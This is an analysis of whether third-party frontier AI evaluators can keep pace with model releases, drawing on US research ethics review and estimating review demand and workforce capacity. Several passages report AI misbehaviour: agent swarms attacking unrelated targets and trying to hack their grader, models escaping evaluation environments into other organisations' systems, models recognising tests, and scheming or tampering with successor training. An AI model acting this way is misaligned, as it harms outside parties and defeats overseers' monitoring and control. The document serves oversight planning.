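# Third-party AI evaluation capacity and the lessons of research ethics review

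## Independent AI evaluation and research ethics review explained

In third-party AI evaluation, an organisation outside the company that built an AI model tests the model or checks the developer's safety claims. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI companies pledged in 2026 to open themselves to more third-party evaluation, but competent evaluators are few and new models arrive quickly. Planners have to ask whether evaluators can keep up with the models that need review, and whether a few bodies or many should do the work.

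Research ethics review in the United States faced both questions earlier. A committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most research on human subjects before it starts and review it while it runs. Workloads outgrew the boards' capacity, and federal rules later required many multi-site studies to use a single board. That history is useful evidence for AI evaluation, but differences between the two kinds of review limit how much of it applies.

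### What an AI evaluation produces

People in the field use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives stricter definitions. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Assessment means either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, so that others can trust that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

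A third-party evaluator is any organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or checks its safety claims. An AI auditor is a third-party evaluator that uses non-public information to verify the developer's claims and practices against a standard.

An evaluation usually produces a written report, though reports vary widely in scope. In September 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a summary of its tests on a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, before release. A year earlier it had reviewed Anthropic's own argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report.

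A third project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered several companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model generates while working through a problem). Each also supplied non-public information on how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information could be published, and METR then wrote the public version. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when the companies release models. A planner who counts "evaluations" could therefore give a test of one model the same weight as a study of several companies.

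### Four kinds of work

A capability test measures what a model can do, particularly where the ability could be dangerous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models at METR for abilities that could speed up AI research. They found that those abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. When models become too capable for a test to measure, evaluators have to build a new one, and a forecast of the capacity they need will leave out that work if it is based only on the number of models.

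Safeguard tests examine the protections around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests or monitors that flag misbehaviour. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes its members' internal process as a capability assessment followed by an assessment of mitigations, and says third parties could have a role in both. For example, METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, according to a company statement reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that could help with a cyberattack may still be fit for release if its safeguards work, so a decision-maker generally needs the results of both assessments.

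An audit of company practice looks beyond the model to the company's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Many risks depend on these as much as on the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives as examples whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments and how the company responds when they flag something. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. They judge that the best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and that the top two are not yet feasible.

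Most existing work therefore falls short of what the word "audit" implies. METR explained in an early note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything. Auditors also have little to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. This seems right to us for loss-of-control risk in particular, but a claim about who can access a model's stored weights, for example, is much easier to check.

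An embedded evaluator works inside the AI company, with access close to an employee's. One argument for embedding is that it allows earlier testing. Apollo Research points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, which is too late to observe problems during training or internal use. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

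The label already covers quite different arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

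*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee. It approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says that this access is not comparable to an employee's, so the pilot falls short of embedding on a strict definition.

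Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. By then, more than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, keep editorial control, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

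Closer access may make it harder for evaluators to criticise staff with whom they share an office and a social life. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" when Krywko interviewed her for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026.

### Who does the evaluating

Nonprofits such as METR do much of the most visible third-party AI evaluation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing revealed safety problems that developers fixed before launch. Both governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in which nine countries and the European Union work on evaluation methods.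 AISI says the network's first guidance document is meant to support the growing number of third-party evaluators.

Commercial firms also conduct evaluations. Anthropic, for example, lists the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators. Academics have tended to contribute public tests, such as Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. OpenAI collaborated on that project, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

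### Institutional review boards

Institutional review boards (IRBs) grew out of the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study. The US Public Health Service began the study in 1932 to record the natural course of syphilis in hundreds of African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the participants who had the disease, and the study went on until the Associated Press exposed it in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The Act required organisations seeking federal health department funding for research on human subjects to set up a board to review it, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

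The Act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles for such research: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The regulations that boards apply today reflect those principles. About 20 federal departments and agencies follow the main set, known as the Common Rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own similar rules for trials of the products it regulates.

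A board has at least five members from varied backgrounds, and no member may review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. Most boards belong to universities. Independent IRBs are usually for-profit companies, and they do not belong to any institution that conducts or sponsors research.

Before a study starts, the researcher submits a protocol, the written plan of what will happen to the participants. The board considers whether the plan minimises risk, selects participants fairly and gives them enough information to decide whether to take part. It can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it, and the researcher cannot enrol anyone until the board approves it. After that, the researcher reports any unanticipated problems, and the board reviews riskier studies at least once a year, a process known as continuing review.

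How much attention a study gets depends on its route:

- Full-board review is for studies that pose more than minimal risk, and for those that involve investigational drugs or devices. A majority of the members must convene, at least one non-scientist among them. Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
- Expedited review is for certain studies within that limit. One experienced member, or a few, can decide without a meeting. Studies under the Common Rule alone then generally need no yearly review, although the FDA still requires one for research it regulates.
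- Exempt studies, such as anonymous surveys, need no IRB review. Federal guidance says that someone who knows the regulations should make this finding, and that the researcher should not.

A clinical trial may run at dozens of hospitals. In the past, each hospital might have sent the same protocol to its own institutional review board (IRB). A single IRB instead reviews the study for all the sites. A site that accepts another organisation's review in place of its own is called a relying institution.

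### How far the comparison goes

| Feature | Research ethics review | AI evaluation | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Board is separate from the research team, though often in the same institution | Evaluator is separate from the developer | Mostly |
| Scarce experts | Boards need qualified members from several fields | Evaluators need skills that match the developer's | Yes |
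| Time pressure | Enrolment waits for approval | Tests often come just before release | Yes |
| Conflicts of interest | Independent boards earn revenue from reviews | Developers control access and may pay | Yes |
| Object of review | A written plan | Usually a working system | No |
| Power | Can withhold approval | Can rarely stop a release | No |
| Criteria | Set out in regulations | Largely unsettled | No |
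| Repetition | Sites of one study share a protocol | Each model is a new object | No |

Because of this difference in power, a backlog at an IRB delays research, whereas a developer whose AI evaluator falls behind can usually still release the model with a thinner evaluation or none. Transluce's published terms let it appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the board's safety committee, but they list no veto. An overloaded evaluation system could therefore appear to outsiders to be working well, because no queue would form.

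Testing a working system gives evaluators direct evidence of its behaviour, which IRBs lack, but that evidence has weaknesses. The same input can produce different outputs, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* warns that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, whereas an IRB's continuing reviews are a year apart. Models may also show evaluation awareness, which means recognising that they are, or may be, under test. In a related experiment that Krywko describes, Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed only whom the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but answers to supposed AI lab employees tended to be more cautious.

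The choice between few reviewers and many depends mostly on how much work they would duplicate. A single IRB saves labour because several boards would otherwise read the same protocol. Ten frontier models each need their own testing even if one evaluator handles them all, although that evaluator can reuse tools and experience from one model to the next. The closer parallel in AI is several evaluators running much the same test on the same model.

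## How many reviews are needed

Before counting reviews, a planner has to decide what counts as one. Public releases are the easiest unit because companies announce them, but they leave out most of the occasions on which someone might want an outside check. Four other units are in use or under discussion:

- Updates to a released model. AISI suggests new tests after significant changes, such as linking the model to web search or letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). It also suggests them after outside developments, such as new agent software that lets users get more out of the same model. A developer's release schedule gives no warning of those.
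- Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model partway through training. Developers save many of them, so a planner needs a rule for choosing which to test. AISI's suggestion is to test when a model overtakes the previous best on general capability benchmarks.
- Models in internal use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that the most advanced future systems will run first inside the companies that build them. Some may never reach the public, and a list of public releases would omit those entirely.
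- A company's practices, which one review can examine for all its models together. Brundage and colleagues favour this unit. They warn against assessing one component in isolation and then treating the result as a verdict on the whole organisation.

Reviewing a company's practices makes the workload depend less on the number of models, since a company that doubles its releases still has one security department and one board. Brundage and colleagues want periodic in-depth assessments, plus extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, so a busy year would still bring more work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a narrower unit of review, in which evaluators verify or falsify a developer's individual safety claims. This gives evaluators precise questions, but the number of reviews then depends on how many claims the company makes.

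### Is it enough to test the final checkpoint?

In September 2026, Apollo Research argued against relying on tests of the final checkpoint, mainly because a developer could lose control of a model while using it internally. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might start running copies of itself inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. A test just before public release would come too late to prevent either.

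Apollo Research gives two further reasons. Evaluators cannot examine the company's procedures by testing the model alone, and good behaviour in a final test is weaker evidence than it seems because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Its main example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. According to Apollo Research, a test at the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

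The incident shows that a model can do harm before it is finished. It is weaker evidence that outside evaluators would have prevented the harm by testing an earlier version, because they would still have needed to run the right test at the right time. Other companies have had incidents too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. Since these incidents began in test environments, extra testing carries some risk too.

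Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn, but argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, takes different skills from building models. One evaluator could pool those skills and use them at several companies, but only if outside review of training became normal practice.

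Apollo Research's argument for early reviews seems strong for loss of control and weaker for misuse. A model that could help someone build a weapon becomes much more dangerous once the public can use it, so a test just before release is still early enough to be useful. The model could be stolen before then, but preventing theft is mainly a matter of the company's security. A planner can therefore accept the argument without adding early reviews in every risk area.

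In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The demand that outsiders take part at those earlier stages is newer.

If they do, a standing team may replace a series of separate reviews. Apollo Research's six-person, four-month pilot at OpenAI amounts to 24 person-months of work. The team will use that time to study one kind of risk, that models will try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. It will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Counting the pilot as a single review would badly underestimate the work.

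### A formula for demand

For reviews of models, annual demand is:

reviews per year = models in scope × (first reviews + repeat reviews per model) × risk areas × separate reviewers per area

A review here means one evaluator examining one model for one risk area, once. A report in which METR tested a model for three risk areas would count as three reviews. Estimates of how many reviews evaluators can complete have to use the same unit so that supply can be compared with demand.

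First reviews take place before a model goes into wider use. Testing only at release requires one review per risk area, and adding reviews during training and before internal use raises that to three. Repeat reviews come afterwards, on a schedule or in response to a change.

The number of risk areas depends on which list the planner uses. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Brundage and colleagues also list four: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Weapons and cyberattacks are separate areas on the European list but both fall under misuse on the other, so the same testing could count as two reviews or one.

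Information security belongs mostly to the company, so multiplying it by the number of models would count the same work many times. Reviews of company practice need their own line:

company reviews per year = companies × (periodic reviews + reviews after major events)

If six companies each needed one periodic review and two event-driven reviews a year, there would be 18 reviews a year in total. Each review could take far longer than testing one model for one risk.

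### What creates the demand

As of December 2026, demand for reviews comes from promises, voluntary agreements and laws, few of which require a company to use an outside reviewer.

| Source | Outside review | If the company finds no qualified evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledges, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise it | The company breaks a promise, but no law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies agree to it | No legal consequence |
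| Executive Order 14409 | None: government agencies do the testing | The question does not arise |
| EU code of practice | Signatories must arrange it, with exceptions | The company may proceed, but must allow for the added uncertainty |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must disclose their use of it | No consequence beyond disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California, from January 2027 | Much the same as California |

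The recent surge began with Amodei's essay of 12 September. It called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, and for outside evaluators to confirm that they had taken enough time over safety. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. The idea came from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Within two days the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators.

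President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Mascellino describes four layers in the Accord: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

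Under the Accord, the external reviewer assesses whether the company's controls work, so the natural unit of review is the company. One engagement a year at each signatory might be enough to comply. That would be six engagements a year, much less work than testing every new model in several risk areas.

The Accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the definitions are missing. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different rigour. A company also need never report a shortage of qualified evaluators, because it can decide for itself who is qualified.

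OpenAI presented its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. A forecast of how many reviews are needed would therefore be higher if it were based on the pledge rather than the Accord.

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, creates work for the government's own testers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies are to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The order contains no public definition of covered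 models, so outside planners cannot count them. The Federation wants federally funded research centres to act as third-party assessors, which would turn some of the government's testing work into demand for outside review.

The EU code, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring third-party evaluation. Signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Signatories must test such models themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test them.

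The code has two exceptions to this duty. One is for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process. The other is for a company that has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified outside evaluator. The company may then go ahead without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators would therefore reduce the number of reviews without necessarily delaying any models. The code also does not cover all of the largest developers, because Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

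California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, report how far outside evaluators were involved. As written, the law appears to let a company comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the California law closely.

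None of the American measures compels a company to hire an outside evaluator. A forecast based only on American legal duties would be near zero and miss most of the work that evaluators are doing now. Those duties could change quickly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before release at the "true frontier". Its proposed system also includes independent assessment by qualified third parties.

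### Low, middle and high cases

Compute thresholds give a rough starting point for estimating the number of models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold by June 2025, an average of about 13 a year since the first, GPT-4, in March 2023. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that the total would reach 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, which implies roughly 20 to 80 new models a year from mid-2025. They expected 45 to 148 models above California's higher threshold by the same date.

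These counts cover models that cross a legal compute threshold, whether or not they are at the frontier. The thresholds are fixed, so as computing gets cheaper, more models will cross them while remaining well behind the leaders. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, a standard that rises as the field advances. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so any count is partly an estimate. The number of models in each case below is therefore an assumption, as are the other inputs.

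| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models in scope per year | 6 | 20 | 50 |
| First reviews per model | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Repeat reviews per model | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Risk areas | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Separate reviewers per area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reviews per year | 12 | 160 | 2,000 |

The low case assumes one leading model a year from each company that signed the Accord, tested once by an outside evaluator in the two areas where it comes closest to a dangerous level of ability. This follows the Frontier Model Forum's view that third-party assessment is particularly valuable for models near or past such a level, or when a developer uses new kinds of safeguard. The Forum represents developers, who have reasons to prefer fewer reviews, but concentrating on the riskiest models has wide support.

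The middle case uses the low end of the range implied by Kumar and Manning's forecast. It covers all four areas on the EU list and includes one repeat review after a significant update.

The high case uses a number near the middle of that range. It adds reviews during training and before internal use, in line with Apollo Research's argument. It also adds two repeat reviews, reflecting the EU code's expectation that companies update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, although an update need not involve an outsider. The second reviewer in each area independently checks the first reviewer's work. No current law or agreement calls for all of this.

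The high total is about 167 times the low one. The number of models accounts for a factor of about 8, and how often each model is reviewed, in how many areas and by how many reviewers accounts for a factor of 20. Deciding how much review each model needs would therefore narrow the range more than better forecasts of AI releases would.

Accepting the argument against relying on the final checkpoint would also require more reviews. In the middle case, adding two earlier reviews in every risk area would double the total from 160 to 320. Adding them only for loss of control, where the argument is strongest, would bring the total to 200.

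The middle case is the best starting point for most planners. The EU code already pushes its signatories towards outside testing in all four areas, but little in current rules supports making a second reviewer standard. Even 160 may be too high if many new models resemble their predecessors. If half of the new models qualified in every area for the code's exception for similarly safe models, and the planner also dropped their repeat reviews, the total would fall to 80.

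### Ordinary AI systems and open-weight variants

Far more AI systems exist than any of these cases include. By late 2025, Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million models, many of them variants of a much smaller number of original models. Reviewing one in a thousand of the hosted models would take 2,000 reviews, as many as the high case. No one proposes to examine them all at the depth discussed for frontier models.

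Ordinary systems may still need some outside checking. Desai argues that expectations should match the risks, and that a process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market. One example of such checking is a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC, which combines an established type of security examination with quarterly technical testing of AI agents. Testing thousands of business products every quarter would produce a very large number of reviews, so a planner should leave these out of the frontier total unless the same specialists would do both kinds of review.

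An open-weight model at the frontier, which anyone can download and modify, belongs in the count like any other. Its first review arguably matters more, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Most modified versions do not need to be counted separately. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute.

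Variants left out of the count can still be dangerous, because a small modification can remove a model's safeguards. Evaluators can address this by testing the original model with the worst modifications someone might make. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result. Testing this way makes the first review longer but avoids reviewing thousands of variants one at a time.

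## How many evaluators there are and what they can complete

Few people outside the AI companies test frontier models for a living. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. These staff also do research, build tests, advise governments and raise money, so they may not be able to complete the 160 reviews a year in the middle case.

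By March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, had already concluded in *Ecosystem Requirements* that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI innovation. The software company Databricks had told the agency that the field was not mature enough to support mandatory third-party audits, and Anthropic had said that most of the talent was in private AI labs.

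Since then, eight organisations have founded the AI Evaluator Forum and published a first standard for evaluations. Several AI companies now let evaluators test models before release, and far more funding is available. Demand has grown too, and evaluators still compete with AI companies for staff.

### The main evaluators

METR's staff numbers in the table come from METR. The other figures come from Brundage and colleagues, who gave separate estimates for only some of the organisations.

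| Evaluator | Specialism | Staff and funding |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Whether developers could lose control of AI agents | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff; mostly donations |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | About 15 to 20 people in January 2026 |
| SecureBio | Biological risks | No separate estimate |
| Transluce | Tests that examine a model's internal workings | No separate estimate |
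| FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs | Attempts to defeat models' safeguards | No separate estimate |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government testing of frontier models | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government testing of frontier models | Substantially fewer resources than AISI |

If the total is about 300 people, AISI employs at least a third of them. This matters for planners because governments tend to choose work that fits their national priorities, and an outside body cannot simply commission work from them. The Forum's founding members are all in the United States or the United Kingdom. Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese models before their release.

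METR's budget is small beside AISI's. In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR said it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work: capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring. Impala's undated profile, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, lists METR's expenses as $8.2 million and its revenue as $13.6 million.

### How much they complete

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine METR evaluation reports for 2025, which covered at least 12 models. By late November 2026, METR had added only two for 2026, one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one on Claude Opus 5.5.

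METR had moved to other kinds of work. Its *Updates* for 2026 include four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two exercises in which testers looked for weaknesses in a company's monitoring of its AI agents. It also carried out two wider risk assessments and investigated the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. That makes about 11 pieces of work, depending on how one separates them.

Some of these were much larger than a test of one model. The Frontier Risk Report, for example, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the team used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges for the section on capabilities. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

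In the units of the demand formula, METR completed at least 12 reviews in 2025 and two in 2026, plus its company-level work. A projection from the 2025 figure would have been about six times the number of model tests METR published in 2026.

Apollo Research appears to have worked faster on smaller tasks. In a job advertisement with a January 2026 deadline, it told engineering applicants that they would run evaluation campaigns "every couple of weeks". That pace would mean about 25 campaigns a year. Each must take far less work than Apollo's embedded pilot at OpenAI, which will take 24 person-months.

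Outsiders cannot reliably count how many evaluations most other evaluators complete each year. Brundage and colleagues explain that evaluators usually work under individually negotiated contracts that restrict what they can disclose. Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors, and governments seldom report on their own tests. Counts based on published reports are therefore only minimums.

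### Why headcount overstates capacity

Evaluators cannot easily move between risk areas. Someone who can tell whether a model is hiding its goals may not be able to judge whether its instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Brundage and colleagues say that audits of weapons risks need deep expertise in the subject as well as expertise in AI.

Evaluators are easier to find for information security, because companies can already hire conventional security auditors and penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission. Far fewer people can assess AI-specific problems, such as how well a company protects its model weights. Planners should therefore count evaluators separately for each risk area.

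Evaluators also have to build the tests they run. Eleven people contributed to the November 2026 capability study by Kinniment and colleagues, which examined models that were already public. Eight of the contributors are among METR's 25 technical staff, so nearly a third of the technical team worked on this one study, though perhaps not full-time.

Between March and June 2026, METR also released software for running evaluations at scale, surveyed how far AI was automating research and published several research notes. Its staff had to respond to two security incidents during the year, including one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but evaluators who hold companies' secrets have to spend time on their own security.

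Larger organisations can divide this work. Apollo Research advertised separate jobs for running evaluations and building its internal tools. However, its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that staff also study the science of scheming, develop a commercial monitoring product and work on AI governance. Not all of Apollo's 15 to 20 people were available for reviews.

AI companies compete with evaluators for staff. Beth Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, wrote that METR, which she leads, was constrained mainly by hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made recruitment partly a fundraising problem. Staff sometimes move from AI companies to evaluators, and Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. Former company staff often bring useful knowledge, but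 they may own shares in their old employer. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, which would further reduce the number of people who could do so.

### Staffing an audit role for role

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team's expertise must match the development team's, role for role. He argues that an audit team cannot audit a development role that none of its members understand.

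Chiodo gives no headcount, but an example shows what his standard could mean. Suppose a company's safety-relevant work divides into 12 roles:

- initial training, later training by reward, and training data
- alignment, and research into the model's internal workings
- tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring of AI agents
- security of model weights, computing infrastructure, product release, and governance

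One auditor per role makes a team of 12. If they all spent two months on a periodic audit, the audit would take 24 person-months, and annual audits of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 144. The earlier example also included two event-driven reviews a year at each company. If three specialists spent a month on each of those, the total would rise to 180 person-months a year, or 15 full-time auditors.

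Permanent teams would need many more people than visiting ones. Keeping 12 auditors at each of six companies would take 72 people, more than METR's technical staff and all of Apollo combined. Planners therefore have to decide whether auditors will visit or stay before estimating how many to hire.

Chiodo's rule is probably too strict if it requires a different person for every role. Some roles overlap, and checking work can take less expertise than doing it. A small team can also answer a narrow question. In March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But that test provided little information about Anthropic's training data or governance, so Chiodo's point still applies to evaluations of the whole company.

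An evaluator does not have to employ all 12 specialists itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the overall conclusions. This makes better use of scarce experts, but the lead auditor has to coordinate the subcontractors and make sure that every role is assigned to a firm.

### What the present workforce could finish

A rough estimate of capacity can start from 300 people. If half of them are technical evaluators who spend half their time on reviews and the rest on research and building tests, they have 75 person-years, or 900 person-months, for reviews each year. The number of reviews they can complete depends on how deep each one goes.

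| Type of review | Person-months each | Reviews per year |
|---|---|---|
| Short exercise, like METR's tests of company monitoring | 1 | 900 |
| Fuller test of one model in one risk area | 6 | 150 |
| Embedded study, like Apollo's at OpenAI | 24 | 37 |

The short exercises took one or two people three weeks, so one person-month is a fair approximation. The figure of six person-months for a deeper review is an assumption. At six person-months each, the workforce could complete 150 model reviews if it did no company audits, slightly fewer than the 160 in the middle case. Setting aside 180 person-months to audit the six Accord companies would reduce that to 120.

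Even 120 is optimistic, because evaluators are not interchangeable. The middle case has 160 reviews, 40 in each of four risk areas. If only a tenth of the 900 person-months came from specialists in biological and other weapons, they could complete 15 of the 40 reviews in their area, even if experts on scheming had time to spare.

Brundage and colleagues similarly think that evaluators could not immediately meet demand if every frontier developer wanted an audit at the highest level of assurance, but that broad coverage at the lower levels is probably achievable if the field attracts more talent.

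### Attempts to add evaluators

The largest announced investment comes from Anthropic and Accenture. In September 2026 each said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) gave the combined figure. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment.

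The Accenture partnership's $2 billion over five years averages $400 million a year. AISI's budget is up to £660,000 per member of technical staff (about $860,000 at $1.30 to the pound), including computing, other employees and all other expenses. At the same cost per head, the partnership could support around 460 technical staff, probably more than the whole field has now.

This is an upper limit on what the money might buy, not a forecast. The companies "expect" to invest the money and have not published a yearly schedule or a hiring target. Much of it could go to computing or software. If Faculty recruits from METR, Apollo and AISI, the partnership will grow but the field will gain little. The partnership would add most to the field by training people who do not yet evaluate frontier models.

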